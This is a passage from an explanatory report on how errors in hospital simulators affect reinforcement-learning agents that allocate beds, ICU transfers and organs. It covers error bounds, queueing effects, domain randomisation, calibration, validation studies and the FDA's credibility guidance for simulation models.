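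$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose the rewards are exact, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02. An L1 error of 0.02 means that 1% of the probability is on the wrong outcome, as when the simulator gives a patient a 4% risk of dying today and the true risk is 5%. The largest possible value is $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, and a policy's value can be off by up to

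$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{2 \times 0.05^2} = 3.8.$$

An error of one percentage point recurs at every step, so it can distort the value by 19% of the scale. Lobel and Parr lower the limit to about 3.2 points and prove that it can go no lower. Their proof compares two tiny worlds, which can be described in medical terms. In the first, worth 20 points, a patient stays stable forever and earns a point a day. In the second, worth about 16.8, the patient has a 1% chance of dying each day and earns nothing after death.

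These limits apply to a policy fixed in advance. An agent instead picks the policy that performs best in the simulator. The simulator's estimate may be too low for the policy that is really best and too high for the one the agent picks. Lobel and Parr show that the agent's policy can therefore fall short of the best one by up to twice the limit, or 6.4 in this example.

This bound is far too loose to certify a hospital simulator. A possible loss of 6.4 out of 20 is 32% of the scale, while the learned ventilator policy beat the best state protocol by about 3 points out of 100. The simulator's probabilities would have to be accurate to within about 0.08 percentage points to guarantee that errors couldn't erase a 3% advantage. Estimating a 10% risk to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 patients, and to within 0.08 points about 540,000. The lemma requires this accuracy for every combination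 of state and action, including treatments that only six patients have received.

The limit is loose because it assumes that every state has the largest error and that all the errors are in the same direction. In most simulators, some errors cancel. But the lemma also makes too favorable an assumption, that the simulator and the hospital have the same states. If doctors can see that a patient is frail but the simulator has no variable for frailty, the true probabilities depend on something missing from the simulator's states. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends limits of this kind to simulators whose observations are also inexact, but those limits still require a known bound on each error.

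### Errors that change the decision

A simulator can be quite wrong and still lead the agent to the right action. In the one-bed example, the agent learned to hold the bed because patient B, who arrives half the time, would gain 0.30 from it. If B's true gain is $g$, holding the bed is worth $0.5g$ and admitting patient A is worth 0.10, so holding is right whenever $g$ is above 0.20. The table shows the consequences in lives saved per 100 pairs of days. In every row, the simulator predicts that holding the bed saves 15 lives.

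| B's true gain | Hold the bed | Admit A | Transfer gap | Lives lost by holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

With a true gain of 0.22, the hospital saves 11 lives instead of the expected 15, but no other choice would have saved more. The error is harmless unless someone has planned around the prediction. With a true gain of 0.18, holding the bed is a small mistake, because the two choices are almost equal near the threshold. The last column shows the loss compared with the best real policy. Some researchers, including Chen and Hu (2021) in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, call this loss the sim-to-real gap instead, so a "small gap" may mean different things in different papers.

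Some simulator errors don't change which decision is best. If the bed helps both patients half as much as the simulator predicts, A gains 0.05 and B gains 0.15. Holding the bed is then worth 0.075, so it is still better than giving the bed to A for a gain of 0.05.

A builder can therefore work out which values would reverse a decision and check whether the evidence rules them out, which it often doesn't. For British ward patients whom an assessor had recommended for critical care, the estimated benefit of prompt admission was 16.2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 31.3. If B were such a patient, admitting A would be better according to the estimate. But the interval extends well past the threshold of 20 points, so the simulator couldn't settle the choice, however well it reproduced the rest of the hospital.

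Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) generalize this idea in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. They want a simulator to give the right value for every policy the agent might consider. The stricter standard of reproducing whole sequences of events wastes effort on details that affect nothing, such as their example of static on a background television. Getting only the highest value right is not enough, because a simulator that valued admitting A at 0.15 and holding the bed at 0.10 would meet that standard and still recommend the wrong action. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already argued that two models are interchangeable for planning if they lead to the same updates of the agent's estimates.

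Average accuracy can be misleading for the same reason. Dann and colleagues note that a model with 99% accuracy can fail at one crucial step, which the agent then learns to reach repeatedly. In their method, one program searches for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, and another corrects the simulator for that policy. In simple control tasks, this reduced the prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the method needs real data about the policies it selects, which a hospital could often get only by trying those policies on patients.

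### Where small errors grow

Crowding magnifies errors. Take a unit with one bed, where patients arrive at random, wait their turn and stay for varying times (exponentially distributed, in the standard model). If the average stay is $S$ and the bed is occupied a fraction $\rho$ of the time, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,S.$$

At 90% occupancy, the wait is nine times the average stay. If real stays are 5.6% longer than the builder assumed, the same patients fill the bed 95% of the time, and the wait becomes 19 of the longer stays, or about 20 of the assumed ones. The table also shows two other units with the same error, with all waits in multiples of the assumed stay.

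| Unit | Assumed occupancy | Real occupancy | Predicted wait | Real wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bed, busy | 90% | 95% | 9 | 20 |
| One bed, half empty | 50% | 53% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Twenty beds, busy | 90% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The twenty-bed unit has much shorter waits because a bed is usually about to come free, but wrongly assuming a four-day stay still almost triples the average wait, from 1.1 days to 3.2. In the half-empty unit, the same error hardly matters.

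An error in the simulator can also change which decision is right. Suppose the agent has learned to keep one of the twenty beds empty for emergencies. The simulated patients need 18 beds on average, so the other 19 are 95% full and the queue is long but stable. If the real patients need 19 beds on average, they fill every available bed, and the queue grows for as long as the policy is in force.

Small risks also add up when patients face them repeatedly. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) studies when to move ward patients to intensive care before they collapse, using data from 174,632 hospital stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Each ward patient gets a risk score from 1 to 10 every six hours. The model gives the probability that the patient will move to another score, collapse, recover or die in the next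 six hours. A policy is a threshold score, and patients at or above it go to intensive care if a bed is free.

When the team drew the probabilities at random from within their statistical margins, simulated mortality changed by 3.8% on average and 8.8% at most. When they instead searched for the most damaging combination of small errors, shifts of around 0.0001 in the probabilities raised mortality by 18% to 23%.

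A patient who spends five days on the ward passes through 20 six-hour steps, so an extra 0.0002 risk of death at each step adds up to about 0.4 percentage points. That is a large error when only 2.2% of patients in these records died on the ward. The same shifts lengthened stays by at most 2.5%, so a simulator may be accurate enough to estimate how many beds are needed but not to predict deaths.

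The first test may make the model look more dependable than it is, because random errors tend to cancel. The second may err the other way, because it requires many errors to combine to the patients' disadvantage. In one such case, five of the model's 130 probabilities lay slightly outside their 95% intervals. The model's dependability is probably somewhere between what the two tests suggest, but confounding could push many estimates in the same direction, which is a reason to take the second test seriously.

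### Experiments that vary the accuracy

Frost and colleagues show how much the timing of decisions can matter. In their diabetes simulator, each insulin decision stayed in effect for 10 minutes to two hours. They trained agents on the records with their original timing, on a version cut into 10-minute steps, and on versions grouped into two-hour or four-hour blocks.

Agents trained on the 10-minute version did worse than those trained on the original timing but better than those trained on blocks. Even a two-hour block can make it hard to tell cause from effect, because in real intensive care records the median delay between a high glucose reading and the increase in insulin that followed was only 14 minutes. Yet 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed used records with altered timing.

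The 10-minute version failed differently, because it split one two-hour infusion into twelve separate decisions. The agent learned to rely on correcting a dose within minutes, and when it couldn't, a dose meant for 10 minutes could run for two hours. An agent that allocates beds would have the same problem if it trained in a simulator that reviews every patient hourly and was then used in a hospital that reviews them at two ward rounds a day.

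Evaluation from past records was fairly accurate for the 10-minute agents, though it had been far too optimistic for those trained on blocks. As predicted, the 10-minute agents mostly did no better than the policy that had produced the data, so a small transfer gap does not show that a policy is good.

Frost and colleagues' remedy is to keep the real intervals and discount each reward by the time that has passed, so a decision lasting $\Delta t$ steps discounts the future by $\gamma^{\Delta t}$. The size of the effect may be different in hospitals, because the simulator's intervals were random, whereas doctors come back sooner when a patient gets worse, and the virtual patients were simpler than real ones.

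In *Evaluating Learned and Rule-Based Policies for Hospital Bed Assignment*, Wong (2022) tested assumptions about the hospital itself. The task was to assign patients to beds so that fewer of them caught infections in hospital. A related abstract, *Sequential Decision Making with Limited Resources*, explains that one of these infections, *Clostridioides difficile*, leaves spores that linger on surfaces, so a patient's risk depends partly on who used the room before. The method first learns how good each bed would be for each patient, ignoring whether the bed is free. It then takes the patients in order of risk and gives each the best bed left.

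Wong built a simulation to see how assumptions about the hospital affect learned and hand-written policies. Policies that put the highest-risk patients first did better than purely greedy ones. To see why the order can matter, suppose one room is clean and the other contaminated. A frail patient has a 2% risk of infection in the clean room and 10% in the other, and a healthier patient has 1% and 3%. Giving the frail patient first choice leads to 0.05 expected infections, and giving the healthier patient first choice leads to 0.11. If the simulator doubles all four risks, its predictions are badly wrong but the best order is the same. If it leaves out contamination, the two rooms look identical and the agent can't learn which patient should choose first.

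### Training for more than one possible hospital

When builders don't know a value precisely, they can train the agent in many simulators that each use a different one, a method called *domain randomisation*. An agent trained on both short and long stays should depend less on either. Chen and Hu prove that, under certain conditions, this can work without any data from the real system. They also find that memory is important, because an agent that remembers what has happened can work out what conditions it faces. After a week in which beds empty late, for example, it can infer that stays are long and stop holding beds.

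Memory helps less with the benefit of a bed. Suppose the builder trains the agent on values of B's gain spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.40. The average gain is 0.25, so holding the bed is worth 0.125 on average, and the agent holds it. If the true gain is 0.15, holding the bed is the wrong choice. The agent could correct itself only if it could learn the true gain after deployment, but no hospital observes how a patient it admitted would have done without the bed.

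The range of simulators also has to include one close to reality. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that uniform random choices almost never produce such a simulator when there are many parameters. With ten unknown parameters and a one-in-five chance of getting each about right, only about one simulator in ten million would have all ten right. Da and colleagues report that too much variation can make training unstable, so some developers widen the range gradually as the agent improves.

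Another approach uses real data to choose the range. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies methods that fit the spread of simulators to existing records before training begins. The known guarantee for uniform variation loosens in proportion to $N^3 \log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate simulators, so going from 10 candidates to 20 makes it about ten times looser. Concentrating on plausible candidates should help if the records are a fair guide to which candidates are plausible.

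*Robust optimisation* chooses the policy with the best result in the worst plausible case. If B's gain could be as low as 0.10, holding the bed might be worth only 0.05, so a robust agent admits A. This protects against the case where B's gain is low, but leads to five more deaths per 100 pairs of days if the true gain is 0.30. Allocation has no neutral option, because any caution about one patient's benefit leaves another patient worse off.

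Grand-Clément and colleagues' results show that planning for the worst case can either increase or reduce early transfers to intensive care, depending on what the worst case includes. When they modelled one patient at a time, the robust policy moved more patients to intensive care than the ordinary one, because the worst case made the ward more dangerous. They then modelled a whole hospital whose manager wants to keep average intensive care occupancy below 72%. On the original estimates, the manager would choose a threshold that moves 27.1% of patients early. In the worst case, that threshold would push occupancy to 74.0%, so a cautious manager would choose the next threshold up, which moves only 10.2% of patients early and keeps occupancy at 71.9%.

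### Recalibrating for the local hospital

Some errors come from using another hospital's numbers. Zhao warns that a policy validated in one hospital may fail in another that documents or staffs its care differently. *Importance of patient bed pathways and length of stay differences*, a study of COVID-19 bed use in England, shows that differences in length of stay alone can cause errors. With national estimates, the model predicted too many occupied ward beds at one London hospital and too few occupied critical care beds. With that hospital's estimates, it predicted too few occupied beds for England as a whole.

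A hospital can fix this by replacing the borrowed numbers with its own, and in a crowded unit even a 5.6% correction is worth making. Lengths of stay and arrivals are good candidates because the hospital observes them directly, but the benefit of a bed is not, because severity of illness would confound an estimate from raw local records.

### Missing mechanisms and effects with the wrong sign

These methods all adjust the numbers in a model without changing its structure, so they can't add a process that the builder left out. Shi and colleagues wanted to reproduce hour-by-hour waits for a ward bed in Singapore. The average wait was 2.8 hours over the whole day but more than four for patients who asked for a bed between seven and ten in the morning, over 30% of whom waited at least six. To reproduce this pattern, the simulator needed three mechanisms: stays that depended on the time of admission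 and discharge, overflow into other wards for patients who had waited too long, and a delay for allocating a bed. When the team removed any one of these, the simulator no longer matched the hourly waits.

A builder might still tune a simpler model until its daily average was 2.8 hours. An agent trained in it could learn that morning requests are no more urgent than others, and varying the average stay across a thousand copies of the model would not correct this. Such variation also would not make up for a simulator that has no way to represent patients who get worse while they wait, or staff who change their behaviour under a new policy.

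An effect with the wrong sign is just as hard to repair. In Grand-Clément and colleagues' single-patient model, 0.09% of patients die after an early transfer to intensive care, and 47.6% die when they are transferred after collapsing on the ward. Both figures are averages from the records, so confounding by severity may account for much of the difference. The robust calculation varies how patients fare on the ward but leaves these two figures fixed. The hospital model also assumes that early transfer never gives a worse chance of survival than transfer after a collapse, so none of the study's worst cases could show early transfer doing more harm.

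Fitting the simulators to records can make them less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, intensive care raised survival by 4.6 percentage points, but raw death rates made it appear to lower survival by 16. A range fitted to those rates would centre on −16 and narrow as more records were added. Every simulator in that range would train the agent to refuse beds, so even a robust agent would refuse them.

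The builder could use a mix of simulators, some in which a bed raises a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points and others in which a bed lowers it by 16. If the two kinds are equally common, the average effect is −5.5 points and the agent refuses beds. If four in five are the helpful kind, the average is +0.8 points and the agent admits patients. The builder's choice of mix therefore determines whether the agent admits patients, and only evidence from outside the simulator, such as a trial or a good natural experiment, can justify that choice.

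## How is a hospital simulator tested?

Builders test a simulator through *verification*, which checks that the program does what they intended, and *validation*, which compares its output with data or events they did not use to build it. Papers often use "validation" more loosely for any comparison with real data, including the data used to set the simulator's parameters. The easiest tests require only the program. In the most demanding test, builders predict the effects of a change before a hospital makes it, then compare the prediction with what happens.

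### Checking the code

Simulators contain ordinary programming mistakes, such as the HealthCraft fault that marked transfers as complete too early. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* (Kakavand, Coemans and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such mistakes in a program that simulates how German patients get kidneys from dead donors through Eurotransplant, an international organ exchange. About every ten simulated days, the program adds new patients and kidneys, offers the kidneys under a slightly simplified version of Eurotransplant's rules, and removes patients who have died or become too ill for a transplant. The team followed individual simulated patients to see whether events happened in a sensible order, ran the program under extreme conditions, and wrote critical parts a second time to compare the results.

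A simulator can be tested on situations where the answer is known. The queueing formula given earlier gives an average wait of nine times the average stay for a one-bed unit that is occupied 90% of the time. If a long simulation of that unit gives seven times, the code is probably wrong.

Builders also vary settings that have no medical meaning. Kakavand and colleagues tried time steps from one day to one year and found that no single length was best for every outcome. Li and colleagues, who built the patient world model for intensive care, normally update each simulated patient every 60 minutes. Updating every 30 or 120 minutes changed the average delay before staff start a task by less than half a minute, but it shifted simulated mortality. An agent rewarded for survival would therefore learn partly from an arbitrary setting, although one rewarded for short delays could ignore the shift.

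Verification can't show that a simulator's assumptions are true. For example, a program can be free of bugs and still wrongly assume that every patient who is denied a ventilator dies immediately.

### Asking people who know the hospital

Experts can often tell when a simulator has left something out. In *Successful implementation of discrete event simulation*, Kramer, Dosi and colleagues (2020) modelled an emergency department in northern Italy that sees about 7,000 patients a month. They drew on past records, their own observations and what staff told them. The department's managers then reviewed the results and chose to carry out one of the simulated reorganisations.

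A reviewer can also check whether a simulator responds sensibly to a change. Li and colleagues raised the number of beds in a simulated unit from 16 to 64 but kept the staff at one nurse, one senior doctor and one junior doctor. As an experienced ward manager would expect, the queue for beds disappeared, but the average wait for routine care rose from about 1.4 hours to around four because more patients shared the same three people.

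Experts can judge waits more reliably than the benefit of a bed, because they see waits every day but can't observe the benefit directly. They may also reject a result because it is surprising, and a simulator that can only confirm what they already think is of little use.

### Matching the data that set the parameters

Builders calibrate a simulator by adjusting it until its output resembles the hospital's records. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) studies whether a hospital should request ward beds before doctors decide to admit patients. The builders tune the capacities of four emergency care areas and the inpatient unit, and compare simulated lengths of stay with those observed in 2019. Because they can adjust five capacities, a close match is partly a result of the tuning.

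Calibration can also estimate missing data. *From Coordination to Personalization* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) reports that De Santis and colleagues used it to estimate treatment times missing from emergency department records. This is a sensible use of incomplete data, but the same records can't then be used to confirm the estimates.

Different simulators can match the same records. Suppose patients wait six hours on average for a ward bed. One builder attributes all six hours to a lack of beds, while another attributes two hours to a lack of beds and four to slow paperwork and cleaning. Both simulators reproduce the six-hour wait. If the hospital then adds enough beds to remove the queue, the first predicts no wait and the second predicts four hours. If the second is right, an agent trained in the first would overvalue beds, and further fitting to the average wait would not reveal the mistake.

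A statistical test can make a simulator look more accurate than it is. *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* (2026) compares one simulated year with one real year. On a graph, the simulated lengths of stay closely follow the shape and spread of the real ones. The study also applies a t-test, a standard check for a difference between two averages. A simulator passes if the test finds no significant difference, so passing is easier with less data. If stays have a standard deviation of four hours, a test on 100 real and 100 simulated patients would miss a true half-hour difference about six times in seven. With 50,000 of each, it would usually detect a five-minute difference, which may be too small to matter. It is more useful to report the size of the error and to decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable for the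 decision being made.

The German kidney model is a good example of how to interpret a match with historical data. Kakavand and colleagues started the simulation with the patients who were waiting for a transplant on 1 January 2006 and ran it to 1 January 2017. The table compares the median of five runs with the national transplant registry.

| | Simulated | Registry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
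| Kidneys transplanted from dead donors | 19,517 | 19,517 | 0% |
| Patients on the waiting list at the end | 11,828 | 11,722 | +0.90% |
| Patients on the list who were fit for a transplant | 7,948 | 7,502 | +5.95% |
| Patients removed through death or poor health | 7,461 | 7,728 | −3.45% |
| Median years from starting dialysis to transplant | 6.95 | 5.81 | +19.6% |

The first row matches perfectly because the builders enter the number of kidneys each year, so the match doesn't test the simulator's predictions. They also enter the number of new patients, which makes the size of the waiting list largely arithmetic. Errors in its size can come mainly from removals and transplants from living donors, and the team estimated the rates of both from the same registry. The last row is more informative because it depends on who gets the kidneys and when. In that row, the simulated patients waited almost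 14 months longer than the real ones. A graph can make a gap like this look small, and Kakavand and colleagues judged the waiting times by eye and found good alignment.

Similar results across the five runs do not show that the simulator is accurate. The runs ended with between 11,758 and 11,963 patients on the waiting list, and the real figure is just outside that range.

The test of the survival forecasts was somewhat fairer, because they came from a formula that Coemans and colleagues had published separately. In the registry, survival without a return to dialysis fell faster than predicted, especially in the first two and a half years. The predicted and observed curves met again about ten years after the transplant. The formula is therefore better suited to comparing policies over a decade than over two years.

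Kakavand and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Germany dropped the European Senior Program, which gives kidneys from donors aged 65 or over mainly to patients who are also 65 or over. The simulated median time from dialysis to transplant rose from 4.33 to 6.97 years for patients in that age group and fell from 7.86 to 7.17 years for younger adults. The gain for younger adults, about eight months, is smaller than the model's 14-month error. Some of that error probably cancels out because it affects both simulated policies, but comparing the model with historical data can't show how much.

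It also can't test an assumption that the new policy depends on. Without the senior programme, doctors would have to decide far more often whether to accept a 70-year-old's kidney for a 50-year-old patient. The model uses acceptance rates from the main programme, where only 5.4% of the kidneys came from donors aged 65 or over. The old rules made this decision rare, so the eleven years of history contain little evidence about it.

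### New patients and new hospitals

A simulator with many parameters can match the data it was built from by fitting chance patterns in them, so a fairer test uses records that the builders set aside. Testing on random patients from the same hospital can detect this overfitting, but those patients had the same doctors and local habits of care as the patients used to build the simulator. Records from later years also test whether the simulator stays accurate when practice changes, and records from another hospital test whether it depends on local habits. Kakavand and colleagues had no later years to use because the quality of the registry's data declined after 2016.

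Li and colleagues tested their world model on patients who were not used to train it. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from one Boston hospital that covers 2008 to 2022. After processing, the dataset included 364,627 patients and 94,444 intensive care stays. They used 80% of the patients for training and the rest for adjustments and testing.

Li and colleagues trained the network to make predictions for any future moment. Given a patient's history and an interval, such as 40 minutes, it returns probabilities for each vital sign and laboratory value, and a rate for each type of event. Earlier programs of this kind generate each patient's future as a chain of events on a separate timeline, which doesn't work in a shared unit. If a bed comes free at 14:00, the simulator must determine who is waiting at that moment and how ill each of them is.

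Rates let the program handle outcomes that exclude one another. If a patient's death rate is $\lambda_D$ and the rate of leaving the unit alive is $\lambda_L$, both per day, the chance of dying in the unit within $t$ days is

$$\frac{\lambda_D}{\lambda_D+\lambda_L}\left(1-e^{-(\lambda_D+\lambda_L)t}\right),$$

as long as the rates stay constant. With a death rate of 0.02 and a discharge rate of 0.30, the patient has a 1.7% chance of dying in the unit within a day and a 25.7% chance of leaving it alive.

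When the network proposes an admission, the patient requests a bed in the discrete-event simulation. When it proposes to start breathing or circulatory support, the simulation creates an urgent task for a nurse, a senior doctor and a junior doctor. Nurses also check every patient hourly, and a junior doctor makes rounds every 12 hours. Each task occupies one staff member until it is finished, so a unit can be short of staff even when it has free beds. Li and colleagues can change the number of beds or the order of tasks without retraining the network.

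In the first tests, which involve no queues, Li and colleagues had the network predict six outcomes for 1,024 records each. For death in hospital, it scored an AUROC of 0.937, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 93.7% of the time. For readmission within 30 days, it scored only 0.682, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the network ranks patients, so it would be the same if the network doubled every risk. They therefore also checked the size of the risks and corrected them on separate patients. Even a perfect forecast of who will die would not show which patients a bed would save.

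A simulator must also generate whole courses of illness, in which each step builds on the one before. The team generated 16 possible courses of up to 14 days for each of 670 patients and compared them with the patients' actual courses.

| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stay in intensive care, days | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| Left intensive care alive | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| Died in intensive care | 5.3% | 7.6% |
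| Started breathing support | 44.2% | 29.7% |
| Started circulatory support | 42.7% | 27.3% |
| Mean hours on breathing support, where staff recorded the end | 20.6 | 38.7 |

The simulator's mean stay is within three hours of the real mean, so it could be adequate for planning beds. It starts breathing support in 50% more patients than doctors did, which would mislead anyone using that figure to plan equipment. It also produces about 30% too few deaths in the unit. An agent rewarded for survival would therefore train on patients who die too rarely, even though the same network ranks individual risks very well.

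*ICare-DT* (2026) describes a "digital twin", a simulated copy of a patient that is updated as new measurements arrive. The twin was trained on intensive care records from 208 hospitals and then tested on new hospitals, using the Boston data. Its forecasts improved as it received more of each patient's data. But on data from the original hospitals, gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, made better forecasts from the same measurements. Any test like this should include a comparison with a simpler method, since a forecast can be accurate just because the task is easy.

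The twin's builders did not test whether it could inform decisions. They propose two checks for any component that predicts the effect of treatment. The first is a placebo check, which looks for an effect that can't exist. For example, admitting a patient tonight can't change yesterday's blood results, so a component that predicts a change has picked up confounding by severity. The second check adds a known effect to the records, such as five extra points of blood pressure after a treatment, and tests whether the component can detect it when measurements are as sparse as they are in practice. The builder should add the effect more often to sicker patients, because doctors treat them more often and the test should include that confounding. A component that fails either check should not be used to train an agent, and one that passes both could still be wrong about the effect of a bed.

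A simulator that passes a test on new data can become inaccurate later, because the patient or hospital it models keeps changing. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) therefore lists continuous revalidation among the duties that come with a digital twin.

### Replaying real patients

An allocation policy matters because it affects queues, and an error in the simulated patients may or may not change that effect. One way to check is to run the simulated unit under two policies, using real patients' recorded courses to generate the requests for care. The program then repeats the runs with simulated patients and compares the difference between the policies in the two sets of runs.

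Li and colleagues compared two rules for ordering staff tasks, using 128 patients held out of training. All of them entered a 128-bed unit at the same moment and stayed for up to a week, so staff were scarce but beds were not. Under the first rule, staff took tasks in the order they arose, and under the second they took urgent tasks first. The table shows how much the second rule reduced waiting for urgent care, in hours per patient, summed over all of a patient's urgent tasks.

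| Nurses, senior doctors, junior doctors | Simulated patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 8 | 15.76 | 14.99 |
| 12, 6, 12 | 8.41 | 7.88 |
| 24, 12, 24 | 1.68 | 1.93 |

At the lowest staffing level, the simulated patients overstate the benefit by only 5%. The same network starts breathing support too often, so the result also suggests that a comparison between policies can still be accurate when the simulated patients have errors.

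However, a replayed patient can't react to delay. If the simulated doctor arrives six hours late, the patient's recorded course continues as though the real doctor had come on time. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters in a related experiment without real patients. They changed the program so that breathing or circulatory support entered a patient's history only once a senior doctor had finished the task. At low staffing, the benefit of taking urgent tasks first fell from 13.41 hours per patient to 9.02. This drop of about a third is far larger than the 5% gap between simulated and real patients. The 9.02 figure can't be checked against the records, because they contain only the delays that happened.

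Replay is even less useful for testing a policy that refuses care, because the records may include no patients who were refused care, as was the case in the ventilator study.

The matched pairs described earlier test whether the network properly uses a patient's history. It closely predicted the difference in recovery but was less accurate about the care those patients needed. Over the next 24 hours, the patients who had just deteriorated generated an average of 2.31 fewer support-related requests than those who had just improved, mainly because there was less support to adjust or stop. The network also predicted fewer requests, but its difference of 0.95 was less than half the real one. The real figure is uncertain, however, with a margin of error that runs from almost zero to 4.66.

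### Same direction, different size

Li and colleagues also ran their policy experiments with the Markov and semi-Markov models. Every main effect had the same direction in all three models. More beds shortened the wait for admission, taking urgent tasks first shortened the wait for urgent care, and moving patients out faster let more patients in. The size of these effects differed considerably between models.

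| | Patient world model | Semi-Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted, 12 beds | 66.1% | 83.3% |
| Hours waiting for a bed, 12 beds | 43.6 | 25.1 |
| Hours waiting for a bed, 32 beds | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Extra patients admitted when four can transfer out at once instead of one | 1.8 per 100 | 8.6 per 100 |

In the first three rows, both models had the same requests for beds. The waits differ because patients stay longer in the world model, and crowding magnifies the effect of longer stays on waits. A manager would reach the same conclusion from either model about whether more beds would help, but 12 beds keep the average wait below 36 hours in only one of them. The last row is just as important to a hospital deciding whether to pay for more transfer staff.

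Agreement on the direction of effects is weak evidence here because the directions were hardly in doubt. A simulator in which extra beds lengthened the queue would have a bug. The sizes of the effects also matter, because a learning agent usually faces trade-offs, such as whether to fill a bed now or hold it for someone sicker, and the right choice depends on how large each effect is.

The disagreement can't be settled by checking how long patients really waited, because MIMIC-IV doesn't record queues or staff schedules. Li and colleagues instead took arrivals, staffing and task times from published ranges and their own scenarios. They say that predicting actual waits would require measured data on how a hospital works. Such data are often lacking. *A health digital twin framework for discrete event simulation* describes another intensive care simulation, by Zhong and colleagues, that was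 also difficult to validate because operational data were scarce.

Even with queue records, these tests could not check how delay affects survival, because the model does not estimate that effect. It learns, in Li and colleagues' words, "conditional associations under historical care practices instead of causal effects".

### Predicting a change

A stronger test is to predict what happens when a hospital changes how it operates. Wenzel, Strapatsas and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Multi-Agent Systems in Emergency Departments*. Their digital twin of an emergency department combines discrete-event and agent-based simulation, and users can set the department's size, staffing and number of patients. The team first checked that the twin reproduced typical performance figures from the literature. They then simulated changes that real departments had already tried and compared the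 effects with the published ones. They conclude that the twin can replicate how a department responds to such changes, and they have begun using software agents to search for allocation strategies in the simulation.

This tests the right thing, because a simulator can reproduce ordinary days perfectly and still respond wrongly to a new rule. In the six-hour example, the published effect of adding beds would show which builder was right. But the team knew the real results in advance, so they could have adjusted the twin, even unintentionally, until it matched them. Wenzel and colleagues also chose strategies that had worked in practice, so a simulator that made every change look helpful would do well. A tougher test would include changes that failed.

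Natural experiments can supply further cases, since a simulator should reproduce the difference between a full unit and a half-empty one.

The most convincing test is to forecast the effect of a change before the hospital makes it. The builders should record the expected effect, with a range around it, and freeze the code. After the change, they should rerun the frozen simulator with the patients who actually came. Suppose the simulator predicted that a new rule would shorten stays by 10%, and stays did fall by 10%, but arrivals also fell that winter. If the rerun shows that fewer arrivals alone would have shortened stays by 7%, the rule shortened them by only about 3%, and the forecast overestimated its effect.

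Improvement after a change is weaker evidence of a simulator's accuracy than a correct forecast. Lygizou and Kalles report that a project by Dosi and colleagues, which combined simulation with staff-led redesign of emergency care, measurably improved waiting times and staff work quality within 18 months. The simulation may well have helped the staff choose a good plan, but judging its accuracy would require comparing the actual improvement with the predicted one.

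A simulator's forecasts are easier to test in national organ transplant systems than in most hospitals, because a new rule starts on a known date and a registry records what follows. The United States has used simulators to help choose such rules. Even there, a correct forecast supports the simulator mainly for similar changes, and an agent may propose a policy very different from any that has been tried. A correct forecast of transplant numbers or queue length also doesn't confirm the simulator's forecast of deaths.

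### How much testing is enough?

Engineers who simulate medical devices, for example to estimate the stress on an artificial hip, have a standard for deciding how much evidence a model needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers first published it in 2018 as V&V 40, where V&V stands for "verification and validation". Engineers first state the *context of use*, which is exactly what the model will help decide. They then rate the risk of relying on the model by how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence they need.

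How much testing a bed simulator needs depends on how it will be used. A planning committee might consult it, along with last winter's figures and the ward managers' views, before choosing between 20 and 22 beds. If the simulator is somewhat wrong, patients wait longer than expected and the committee can revise the plan. For this use, it might be enough that the simulator closely matches data from a winter that its builders set aside for testing. An agent trained in the same simulator might instead decide which patient gets the last bed. The simulator would then supply most of the evidence for the agent's policy, and an error could kill someone before anybody noticed it. This use would also require evidence about how a bed affects each kind of patient, which matching waiting times cannot provide.

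The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes a similar approach. It released a draft in December 2021 with a nine-step framework that Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, describes as based heavily on V&V 40. In a commentary on the draft, Lenz (2022) writes that the FDA had found companies often submitted models without explaining why anyone should trust them for the purpose at hand. The FDA released the final version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, in November 2023.

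The guidance covers models based on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles, but not standalone machine learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. It therefore excludes patient world models, as well as any hospital simulator that isn't part of a device submission. Simulators built on neural networks most need testing, because their assumptions are harder to inspect than a queueing model's, yet they have no standard written for them. A hospital can still apply the same reasoning. Before testing, it can write down the decision, the harm a wrong answer would do and the largest error it could accept, so that the results don't influence that limit.

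## Have simulated predictions held when real allocation rules changed?

Organ transplants in the United States provide the best available test of simulated predictions. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the allocation rules for the whole country. Analysts simulated new rules for livers (2013), kidneys (2014) and lungs (2023) before they took effect, and researchers could later compare the predictions with national records.

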